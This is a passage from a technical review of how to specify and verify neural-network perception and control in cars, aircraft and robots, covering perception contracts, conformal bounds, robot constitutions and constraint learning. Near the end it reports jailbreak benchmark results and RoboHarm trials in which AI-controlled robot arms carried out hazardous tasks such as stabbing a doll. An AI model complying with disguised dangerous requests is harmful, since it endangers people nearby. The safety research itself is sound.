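Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why it is hard to formally specify the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears. An engineer writing the rule as a condition on pixels would have to describe every position, shape and orientation in which a stop sign can appear. Pedestrians are even harder to describe, because they bend, carry things, push bicycles and may be hidden by parked cars.

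In practice, developers define the concept through labelled examples, so the definition is only as consistent as the people who label them. In the experiment mentioned earlier, by Kulesza and colleagues (cited by Shahbeigi and Hawkins), people labelling web pages agreed with only 81% of their own labels after four weeks. If each page had one correct label, at least one of the two labels was wrong whenever they differed, so the average error rate across the two rounds was at least 9.5%. Nobody could use labels of that quality to confirm that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, the limit that SMIRK's developers set for short distances.

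The inconsistency found in labelling web pages may not fully apply to pedestrians, because most pictures of people are easy to label. It probably matters most for unusual cases, such as a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window, which are also the cases a safety requirement most needs to settle. Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that helps people organise their labels as their idea of the concept develops. It made the labels more consistent, but it cannot settle whether "pedestrian" should include the person on the scooter.

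Seshia and colleagues avoid the definition by constraining the whole vehicle. Other researchers have looked for a network-level replacement for it. Each replacement is itself a specification, so someone must be able to tell whether it is right.

### Requirements that people can read

Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which state some things that must be true of a concept without trying to define it. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of describing pedestrians with a moving wire-frame figure, an idea that some older detection methods used successfully.

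Body height is a simpler example. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person H metres tall and d metres away appears 1,000 × H/d pixels tall. Assuming pedestrians are between 0.5 and 2.2 metres tall, one 20 metres away must appear between 25 and 110 pixels tall, and a program can reject any detection outside that range. The program needs no definition of a person, and a reviewer can see what it assumes.

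A reviewer can also see the rule's flaws. Someone lying on the road may be only 0.3 metres high and would appear 15 pixels tall, so the rule would reject a correct detection. Even a perfect height rule would accept a lamp post of the right size. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think partial specifications are workable but find it hard to say when one is sufficient. They expect developers to need monitoring in operation as well.

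Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose using test data as the network's specification. Developers usually split one collection of images into training and test data, so the test data reflect whatever images they collected. Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to specify the test data first, based on the conditions in which the product will operate. In their example, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night.

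Safety engineers can check such a table against traffic and weather records, and a catalogue of 1,469 known hazards for computer vision can help them find missing conditions. But the table sets averages, so it cannot express a hard constraint. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user can still reach 90%. The number of combinations grows quickly as engineers add conditions, and real conditions may stop matching the table after the product goes on sale.

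Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, proposes extracting a generally accepted description of a concept such as "pedestrian" and comparing the training data with it. If the description included wheelchair users and the data did not, the comparison would reveal the gap. The method depends on people agreeing on the description, and the paper does not test whether they would.

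### Human performance as the standard

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also mention research that uses human perception to specify how well a network must cope with geometric changes to an image. Engineers could show people pictures of a pedestrian rotated further and further, record when they stop recognising the pedestrian, and require the network to match their performance up to that point. The same procedure would work for blur or fog.

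The people in the experiment set the standard, so nobody has to check a formula for the concept. The requirement is also easy to defend in public, because a car that misses a pedestrian whom most people can see is hard to excuse. But the experiment uses a limited number of pictures, so the standard is statistical and cannot cover every image. It also requires nothing of the network in conditions where people fail. In thick fog, for example, both people and the network may miss the pedestrian, so the car needs a different rule, such as slowing down.

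### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues let a second neural network stand in for the missing definition. Developers train this specification network, *g*, only to recognise stop signs. The requirement for the driving network, *f*, is then

g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

for every image x. A verifier can work with this formula, because it can translate both networks into arithmetic and search for an image on which *g* answers "yes" and *f* does something other than slow down. Xie and colleagues added this ability to an existing verifier, Marabou, without major changes to its core.

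Xie and colleagues tested simpler properties of this kind on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required the main network to choose a certain class whenever the specification network recognised it. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this property, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the images' low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. The digit networks failed every test except one, which ran out of time. The networks had at most a few dozen hidden units, so the experiments show that the method works but not that it can handle the networks in a car.

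They also used an autoencoder as a specification network to exclude unrealistic images. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild its training images, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If the property applies only to images that the autoencoder rebuilds well, the verifier returns counterexamples that look more like real data than like random noise and are therefore more useful to developers.

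A specification network has the same weakness as a network trained to label drives safe or unsafe, because its standard also comes from its training data. If the specification network misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the formula requires nothing of the driving network. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply approved specification networks. Each specification network would then have an accountable owner, who would still have to test it on labelled images. The verifier's proof would therefore depend on a statistical estimate of how often the specification network is right.

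### Specifications taken from the network itself

Developers can also derive a specification from the network's own behaviour, for example from its activation pattern, the list of units that are active for a given input. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a monitor that records these patterns after training and raises an alarm when a new image produces an unfamiliar one. A developer could go further and require that every input with a certain pattern get the label "pedestrian". Fixing the whole pattern reduces a ReLU network to a linear formula, so a verifier can check this requirement exactly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of the language researchers use to write problems for verifiers, gives access to the hidden layers, so developers can write such conditions in a standard form.

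A pattern of active units can cover images that are far apart in pixel values, which local robustness cannot. But nobody can tell from a list of active units whether it describes pedestrians. If a network has learned to treat snow as evidence of a bear, its pattern for bears will include the snow, and the proof will show that the network makes this mistake consistently.

A second way is to approximate the network with simple formulas and prove that it stays close to them. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, using linear formulas that each have a margin for error. The verifiers had to check whether the network's output stays within the margins. The best tools proved 59 of the 60 cases and found a counterexample to the other. An engineer can use the formulas in place of the network when analysing how the aircraft moves.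 But the formulas only describe what the network does, so they cannot show that it steers correctly.

### Physical quantities in place of pixels

The taxiing benchmark also avoids the need to write a specification in terms of pixels. It puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the steering network. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and it produces the picture the camera would record. The combined network has four inputs instead of one per pixel, so engineers can again write a specification in terms of position and angle.

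Another benchmark applies the idea to estimating the distance to a vehicle ahead. The generator draws the view from the car using a given distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. For a small range of distances and scenes, the estimate must stay within a slightly larger range around the same centre. This is close to the requirement an engineer would set for an ordinary distance sensor. α,β-CROWN proved that the requirement held in 8 of 21 cases, found violations in 12 and left one unsettled.

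An engineer can read this specification as easily as the head-on property for ACAS Xu, but its meaning depends on the generator. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so if the generator was trained without fog, the proof gives no guarantee for fog. The proof also assumes that a picture generated for a distance of 20 metres shows a vehicle at 20 metres. In the benchmark, the designers trained the generator together with the network that estimates the distance, so the two could share an error and still be consistent with each other. Engineers can compare generated pictures with photographs taken at measured distances, but only for a sample, while the proof relies on every picture in the range.

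## Contracts that connect a network's errors to the safety of the whole system

Seshia and colleagues propose a minimum-distance rule for the whole vehicle, which avoids defining a vision network's task. But the team that trains the distance network still has to know how accurate it must be. Whether occasional errors of 5 metres are acceptable depends on how the controller uses the estimates, so neither the vehicle's specification nor the network's test accuracy is enough to determine it.

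*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends verifying each component separately and then checking that each one guarantees what the next one assumes. Engineers could in principle put the network, the controller and the car's physics into one model and verify everything together, but the agenda describes this as generally intractable.

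### What one component may assume about another

A contract states what a component may assume and what it must then guarantee. In *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), a component meets its contract if it satisfies the guarantee in every environment that satisfies the assumption. If the assumption is false, the contract requires nothing of the component.

Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, apply this to a car that must always stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead. They divide the car into a perception part and a driving part. The perception part guarantees that its measurement of the lead car's position has a bounded error and is at most 0.1 seconds old. The driving part guarantees a measured gap of two seconds' travel plus the error bound. Three conditions must then hold:

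- The perception part assumes nothing about the lead car beyond what the whole car's contract already assumes.
- Every measurement that the perception part may deliver satisfies the driving part's assumptions.
- The two guarantees together imply the two-second gap.

An optimisation program searched for the worst violation of each condition and found none. The old measurements need no extra margin, because they show the lead car where it was a moment ago, closer to the follower. Only the measurement error can make the lead car look farther away than it is.

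Sharf and colleagues also ran 100 simulations in which the lead car braked and accelerated as hard as it could, and the gap was always large enough. But they generated the errors and delays within the agreed bounds, so the simulations test the reasoning but not whether a real camera would stay within those bounds.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract specifies, for each true state *x*, the set M(x) of outputs the perception system may produce. Miao and colleagues require two conditions. As in their equation for the following car, *h* is perception, *g* is the controller, *f* is the physics and *e* is the environment. R is the control invariant set, in which the system must stay.

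- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state *x* in R and every environment *e* that the contract covers.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every state *x* in R and every output *y* in M(x).

Conformance means that the network's output always lies in the allowed set. Correctness means that any output in that set keeps the system in R. If both hold, the system never leaves R.

Engineers can prove the correctness condition with ordinary tools for controllers because it does not involve the network. Testers can check the conformance condition by comparing the network's estimates with true values, since this condition does not involve the brakes. Retraining the network requires repeating only the conformance check.

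For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the safe-distance formula gave a required gap of 43 metres. If the contract allows distance estimates to be wrong by at most 5 metres, an estimate of 48 metres means a true gap of between 43 and 53 metres, so the controller must keep the estimated gap at 48 metres or more. As a result, the car sometimes stays 10 metres further back than it needs to. Errors in speed add to the margin. If the lead car is really travelling at 19 metres per second rather than 20, it stops in 2.4 metres less, and the estimated gap must be just over 50 metres.

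Now suppose that fog causes an error of 8 metres, so the estimate is 48 metres when the true gap is 40. The correctness proof is still valid, but conformance is false, so the guarantee no longer holds. The cars collide only if the lead car brakes about as hard as the formula allows and the follower responds about as badly as the formula allows. In the worst case, the follower hits the lead car at about 5 metres per second.

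An estimate that is 8 metres too short also breaks the contract, but it only makes the car stay further back than necessary. Engineers could therefore set a strict limit on overestimates and a looser one on underestimates. Underestimates still need a limit because needless hard braking can also kill people, as SMIRK's developers recognised.

### Learning a contract for an automated landing

Engineers rarely know in advance how large a network's errors will be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learned a contract from data for a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. From 2.3 kilometres out, the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing. The researchers varied the brightness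 of the scene and the angle of the sun. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample about 40,000 combinations of aircraft state and lighting, and run the actual perception code on each.
2. Fit one function that predicts the typical estimate for each state, and another that gives a radius around it containing a chosen share of the estimates. Together they form the contract.
3. Calculate every position that the aircraft could reach if perception returned any value the contract allows.
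4. If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, remove the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, and repeat.

After 12 rounds, the method found a set of lighting conditions in which every output allowed by the contract leads to a safe landing. All 30 random test landings in those conditions stayed inside the boxes. In the conditions the method had removed, 8 of 10 landings failed.

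An engineer might easily have missed one of the removed conditions: at nearly normal brightness, with the sun at certain angles, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. Some dim scenes were acceptable because the sun made up for the low light. The method produced this detailed environment assumption without anyone having to write it by hand.

### Correcting estimates on the road

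A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state. In a moving car, however, the software has only an estimate and must work out which true states could have produced it. Miao and colleagues trained another neural network to do this, using 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving. Their software then selects the riskiest state in the resulting set and passes it to the controller. In the 48-metre example, the controller would act as if the gap were 43 metres.

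With the correction, 33 of the 45 bad-weather scenarios that had failed before ended safely. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not avoid failures by driving very slowly. In the other 12 scenarios, according to the logs, the true state was sometimes outside the set, so conformance had failed. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

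The results also depended on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller but only 6 with another. How much perception error a car can tolerate therefore depends on its controller as well as the network.

The method also assumes that an action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for distance, since braking hard enough for a gap of 43 metres is also hard enough for a gap of 53. It is less plausible for steering, because cars near the left and right edges of a lane may be equally at risk but need opposite corrections.

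### Calculating how good the network must be

Engineers can also derive the network's requirement from the system's requirement. If the car must keep a true gap of 43 metres and its controller keeps an estimated gap of 48, the network may overestimate the distance by at most 5 metres. This operation, called the quotient, takes the contracts for the whole system and for the part that exists, and returns the loosest contract for the missing part. Pacti, the tool that Incer and colleagues built, calculates quotients for contracts made of linear inequalities, though it may return a slightly stricter contract that is easier to read.

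In the example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and a network classifies what is on the crossing as a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Tests of the network produce a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often it gives each label to each kind of object. One entry is the true-positive rate for pedestrians, TP, the share of pedestrians that the network labels correctly. The car's distance *d* to the crossing ranges from 1 to 10 units.

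- The system must satisfy its pedestrian rule with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d).
- If TP is at least 0.6, the controller guarantees a probability of at least 1.58 TP − 0.622.

The system meets its requirement if the second expression is at least as large as the first. Solving for TP gives the network's contract:

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and TP ≥ 0.6

| Distance | Probability the system must reach | True-positive rate the network must reach |
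|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

These system requirements only illustrate the calculation. No regulator would accept them, and at a distance of 10 they don't require the system to satisfy the rule at all. The calculation can also reveal that a requirement is impossible. If the car had to satisfy the rule with 99% probability at every distance, the network would need a true-positive rate of 102%. Even with a perfect detector, this controller's contract gives a probability of only 95.8%, so the engineers would have to improve the controller, or the analysis of it, before training a better network.

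The controller's contract comes from a model that uses the confusion matrix to set the probability of each label at each step. The model does not account for a detector that keeps missing the same pedestrian, so a network could meet the required rate while the car satisfies the rule less often than calculated.

### Bounds on a whole run

Conformal prediction, the statistical technique used earlier to select translations, can limit errors over a whole run without assuming that they are independent within it. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, record the largest perception error in each of many calibration runs and sort these errors by size. With N runs and an allowed failure probability of α, the bound is the error at position

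k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, *k* is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound.

If the network is accurate in most states and poor in a few, a single error bound is looser than necessary for most of them. Geng and colleagues divide the system's states into regions and calculate a bound for each. The failure probabilities allowed in the regions add up to α. A verification tool then calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. With probability at least 1 − α, the system stays within the calculated states for the whole run.

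The test used a simulated car that must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, while a network estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the calculated sets of states were about a fifth smaller than those from the best method whose bounds varied with time. The errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of test runs, close to the 95% target. The smaller sets took 256 hours to calculate, compared with 48 hours for the other method.

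### A proof that depends on a sample

Conformance must hold in every state and environment that the contract covers, but testers can check only a sample. For the landing contract, Li and colleagues used a standard inequality to estimate how far the sample could mislead them. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of conforming outputs is at least

measured share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of samples. They measured 92.4%, and with 40,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 91.5%. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and they fitted theirs to the same samples.)

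A share of 91.5% falls well short of every output. In the 30 successful test landings, about 410 of the 30,000 estimates violated the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The proof does not cover a landing with even one such violation. In one of the 30, the aircraft left the calculated range of positions but stayed inside the boxes. These test landings suggest that the aircraft tolerates brief errors, but the proof does not establish this.

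The sample also represents only the conditions in which the researchers collected it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network on a real drone to return a region that should contain the true position of a landing pad. The region missed the true position in only 0.19% of measurements. The researchers then changed only one software setting, the size of the camera's image buffer. Increasing it made the images lag further behind the drone's movement, and the miss rate rose in steps to 11.05%.

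Very small failure probabilities again require long tests. In conformal prediction, *k* cannot exceed N, because only N errors were recorded. A bound that fails in at most one run in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration runs, all from the conditions in which the product will operate.

Every engineering guarantee depends on measurements, including the figure for a car's brakes, but some measurements are more trustworthy than others. Miao and colleagues point out that, unlike with traditional sensors, the boundary between where learned perception works and where it fails is poorly understood. Engineers know that ice and worn pads weaken brakes, so they can test for both, whereas the effect of glare on the runway was discovered only by searching through thousands of simulated images. Correctness can be a hard constraint on the controller, but the claim that the whole product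 is safe is only as strong as the evidence that the network conforms to its contract.

### Checking the assumption during operation

One response is to monitor the contract's assumptions while the product operates. Seshia and colleagues would ideally use the weakest assumption that still guarantees safety, but they accept that engineers may need a stronger one that the system can check. For example, the following car's controller needs the distance estimate to be within 5 metres of the true distance, but the car cannot check this without a measurement of the true distance. It can more easily check that the air is clear, but requiring clear air rules out some foggy drives in which the estimates would have been good enough. Engineers also have to show through testing that the error stays below 5 metres in clear air.

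A second sensor can check the error more directly. Suppose a radar measures the gap to within 1 metre. If the camera is within 5 metres of the truth, the two readings differ by at most 6 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm when they differ by more. In the fog example, the camera is wrong by 8 metres, so the readings differ by at least 7 and the alarm goes off. If the readings pass the check, the camera's error could still be as large as 7 metres, so a controller that relied on the check would need an estimated gap of 50 metres instead of 48. The check also fails if something disturbs both sensors in the same way.

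### Falling back when the uncertainty is too large

An alarm is useful only if the system can still do something safe. In the drone experiment, the software landed the drone only if the region that should contain the pad fitted inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Otherwise, the drone flew to a new position and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials, while a version that always relied on its first measurement succeeded in only one. Ten successes in 10 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Sun and colleagues note that a new measurement is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the last.

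Unlike a drone, which can hover while it measures again, a car on a motorway keeps moving, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre such as slowing down. The car must start that manoeuvre while there is still enough room. If the monitor raises the alarm when the estimated gap is 48 metres but the true gap is 40, the car is already closer than the 43 metres it needs.

### Different bounds for different conditions

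Engineers can also use different error bounds for different conditions. If the distance error is at most 5 metres in clear air and 10 in fog, the car can keep an estimated gap of 48 metres in clear air and 53 in fog. Koopman and colleagues proposed a similar approach for braking, in which the operational design domain is divided into small pieces.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on real driving images and calculated its results separately for each combination of weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method gives each combination its own contract, with an estimated success rate and a measure of how little evidence supports that estimate, and updates both as new data arrive. Engineers can then forbid driving in conditions where the detector is known to perform poorly, and collect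 more data where its performance is uncertain.

The car must still recognise which condition it is in, and a few mistakes can make a contract based on little data unreliable. If the software wrongly recorded 1% of the 4,242 clear-day observations as fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's apparent success rate in that fog would rise from 23% to about 51%. Herd and colleagues found the same effect when they deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy category. They tested contracts for only one component and left connecting them to a planner's or controller's contracts for future work.

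## Constraints on models that turn camera images directly into actions

A perception contract limits the errors of a component that reports a specific fact, such as the distance to the car ahead. Some newer products have no such component. A vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the pan on the table", and outputs motor commands for a robot. End-to-end driving models similarly turn camera images into a car's movements.

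### No estimate between the camera and the motors

In the car-following system, perception *h* produced estimates and a controller *g* turned them into commands. A VLA replaces both with one network, π:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(image(xₜ, e), instruction))

A perception contract can't be applied to π, because π never outputs a distance or a list of objects. The network may compute something like a distance internally, but it would be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers.

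Training does not require anyone to define these quantities either. Developers start with a network that has learned from images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks, often while a person controls them remotely (survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026).

When a model turns camera images directly into actions, engineers can still cap the speed of a joint or the force of a grip, because those limits apply to the model's commands. They can also write a minimum-distance rule for the whole robot and check it in a simulator, where the true distances are available. But on the real robot, a safety filter can check that rule only if another component measures the distance.

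Such models are already used outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that picked metal brackets out of bins. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts.

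*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that learned to open a pedal bin with a four-legged robot by practising in a simulation it had built of the bin. For cars, Nvidia has released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that also writes out its reasoning. The newsletter *Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that Mercedes-Benz planned to have the technology on roads in early 2026. Written reasoning helps people review an incident, but a filter could rely on it only if the car's movements always followed from the text.

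DeepMind's robots have one readable interface. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the task and calls the VLA as a tool. A program can therefore inspect the instruction "put the pan on the table" before the arm moves. But the instruction doesn't specify where on the table to put the pan, which may determine whether a child can reach it.

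### Robot constitutions

A formal rule against placing a hot pan beside a child needs predicates for "hot", "pan", "child" and "beside". Kettles, irons and knives need further rules. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier DeepMind model, calls such common-sense constraints "innumerable".

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, write the rules in plain language instead, as a "robot constitution" that goes into a model's prompt. The model judges whether an instruction violates any of the rules in the scene the camera shows. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model rejects the instruction under a general rule about addressing hazards, "particularly those involving fire or electricity", although that rule doesn't mention stoves.

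The researchers generated both the rules and the test questions by machine:

1. They took images from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
3. The vision-language model invented several contexts for the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
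4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the undesirable actions, and the researchers assembled these into constitutions.

The ASIMOV benchmark includes questions based on hospital injury reports. It contains 2.9 million instructions, and people voted on the right answer for 1,140 of them.

With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. Automatically revising the rules of one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

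### What plain-language rules do better

Plain-language rules can cover situations that the people who wrote them never imagined. SMIRK's requirements left out people lying on the road, but a model given the rule "do not run over people" needs no separate condition for posture. Plain-language rules can also take account of context. Sermanet and colleagues note that picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler. A formal rule would need to list every such exception in advance.

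More people can also check these rules. The participants Siu and colleagues tested were poor judges of formal specifications, but a nurse or a parent can read "keep hot things away from children" and object that it leaves out sharp things. This is the main argument of Sermanet and colleagues, who want people to be able to read and change whatever rules a robot follows. Because laws and customs differ, they don't propose one universal constitution.

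For hazards like the hot pan, nobody has a formal rule that works in every kitchen, so the alternative to a judge model is often no rule at all. A judge that disagrees with people 16% of the time can't guarantee safety, but a check that catches most bad instructions is much better than none, and it can improve whenever a better model replaces the judge.

### How often the judge is wrong

The 84.3% is hard to convert into an accident rate, because some of the errors are harmless instructions that the model rejected, and people disagree about what is desirable. The researchers deliberately made the scenes hazardous, so everyday instructions are probably easier to judge. But many of the machine-generated questions are too easy because a model can answer them without looking at the picture. For example, swinging a chainsaw around is unsafe in almost any room. Sermanet and colleagues therefore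 also collected questions by hand in which the picture matters, such as whether to place paper or a finger under an object.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a later version, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, adds video, and tests whether models stay within a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, no model reasoned adequately about those limits. Models were also better at interpreting danger in text than in video, and small models running on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

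ASIMOV-Agentic, a test from July 2026, evaluates a reasoning model that directs a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities it tests: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop, keeping the VLA from tasks it is unlikely to complete, and asking a person when something is unclear. *ARC* describes this test as necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

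The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and contains several hundred dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网. This is rapid progress, but the higher score belongs to a general-purpose model, not the VLA that moves the arms. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts will succeed.

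Tests on real hardware have gone much worse. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlling robot arms were told to carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. Leong (2026) reports the result described in the title *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*. RoboHarm measured refusals by the models that controlled the arms, but a separate judge with written rules might refuse more often.

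A judge also has to act in time. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely Gemini Robotics ER 2 can find the moment in a video when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 48 centimetres in that time. They also found that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the same feature in earlier models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

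None of this is a hard constraint, which would divide all possible executions into permitted and forbidden ones. "Keep hot things away from children" doesn't specify whether 80 centimetres is far enough. That flexibility is useful because a safe distance for a twelve-year-old may be unsafe for a toddler, but it gives a verifier no exact property to prove.

### Training a model to avoid costs

Developers can also try to build safety into the VLA itself. SafeVLA uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance while limiting the expected total amount of unsafe behaviour. Because the limit applies to an expected total, it allows individual violations. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, and *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) finds that it often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious.

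ShieldVLA trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid every unsafe state from its current state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can, and focuses on returning to safety when it is near an unsafe state, so the robot does not learn to trade safety against progress. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by grading scenes against a written rubric, which could include hot pans and children. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the share of tasks completed by 13 percentage points.

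Trial and error on a real robot is expensive and can cause harm. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the VLA on predicted video. A world model predicts what the camera would show after each action, from which the method estimates progress and the risk of collision. Mistakes during this training cause no damage, but the robot learns to avoid only the accidents that the world model predicts.

These methods can teach a model to avoid hazards for which nobody has written a formula, but the model only tends to avoid them, so this is not a hard constraint. ShieldVLA's safety cost is still 43% of SafeVLA's on average, and its critic is learned and applies a standard that comes from another learned component.

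### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning is meant to recover an explicit rule from the behaviour of people who already follow it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divides the space of possible states into cells and works out which are forbidden. The method assumes that the demonstrators obey the rule and otherwise do the task as efficiently as possible.

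Suppose a person moves a pan across a table divided into squares, with three rows (a, b, c) and four columns (1 to 4). The pan starts at b1 and has to reach b4, and each move to a neighbouring square carries the same penalty. The person moves the pan through a1, a2, a3 and a4 to b4, which takes five moves.

1. Every square on this route is allowed, because the demonstration was safe.
2. Going straight along row b would have taken only three moves, so the person must have had a reason not to.
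3. At least one square on the straight route must therefore be forbidden. Its two ends are allowed, so it is b2 or b3, or both.
4. In a demonstration of another task, the person moves a pan from a3 to b3. This shows that b3 is allowed, so b2 is forbidden.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **b** | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
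| **c** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With thousands of cells and many demonstrations, a solver applies the same reasoning by marking each cell as 0 (allowed) or 1 (forbidden) so that every demonstrated route contains only zeros and every route that scores better on the task's objective contains at least one 1. The number of cells grows rapidly with the number of robot joints, so *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) describes the forbidden region with a few adjustable parameters instead.

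*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) turns the inference into a game. One player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint permits. The other changes the constraint to penalise whatever the first player does that the expert does not. Demonstrations of several tasks help, as the second demonstration did for b3, because a safety rule should hold whatever task the robot is doing. The approach is still developing. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies a learned collision-avoidance constraint to a quadcopter.

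The bottom row shows a problem that more computing cannot fix. The route through row c also takes five moves, so the person had no reason to prefer it. They could have made the same moves whether row c was forbidden or allowed, so the demonstrations cannot show which rule is right. A robot that treats everything absent from the demonstrations as forbidden cannot do anything new, but one that treats it as allowed may put the pan in front of a child.

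The method's assumption that people take the easiest allowed route can also be wrong. If the person went around b2 out of habit, the method will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. And if all the recordings come from kitchens without children, people will have put hot pans wherever was convenient, and the method will correctly infer that those places were allowed. It cannot infer from these recordings that some of those places would be off limits with a child present, especially if its cells record only the pan's position.

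Unlike a constitution, the inferred rule is exact, so a planner can enforce it as a hard constraint on every movement. But the rule may be wrong. Its failure rate depends on how many of the real prohibitions the demonstrations revealed, which can't be determined from the demonstrations themselves.

Specification mining is a broader version of the same idea, in which software proposes rules from documents or recorded behaviour. The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, by Xi Zheng and 13 co-authors, recommends treating these proposals as hypotheses that verifiers, tests and people should check, and recording each rule's source and assumptions. It also describes SAFE, a system that turns written accident reports and road sketches into simulated crashes. Accident reports provide examples of behaviour that went wrong, which safe demonstrations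 lack.

### Putting an explicit interface back

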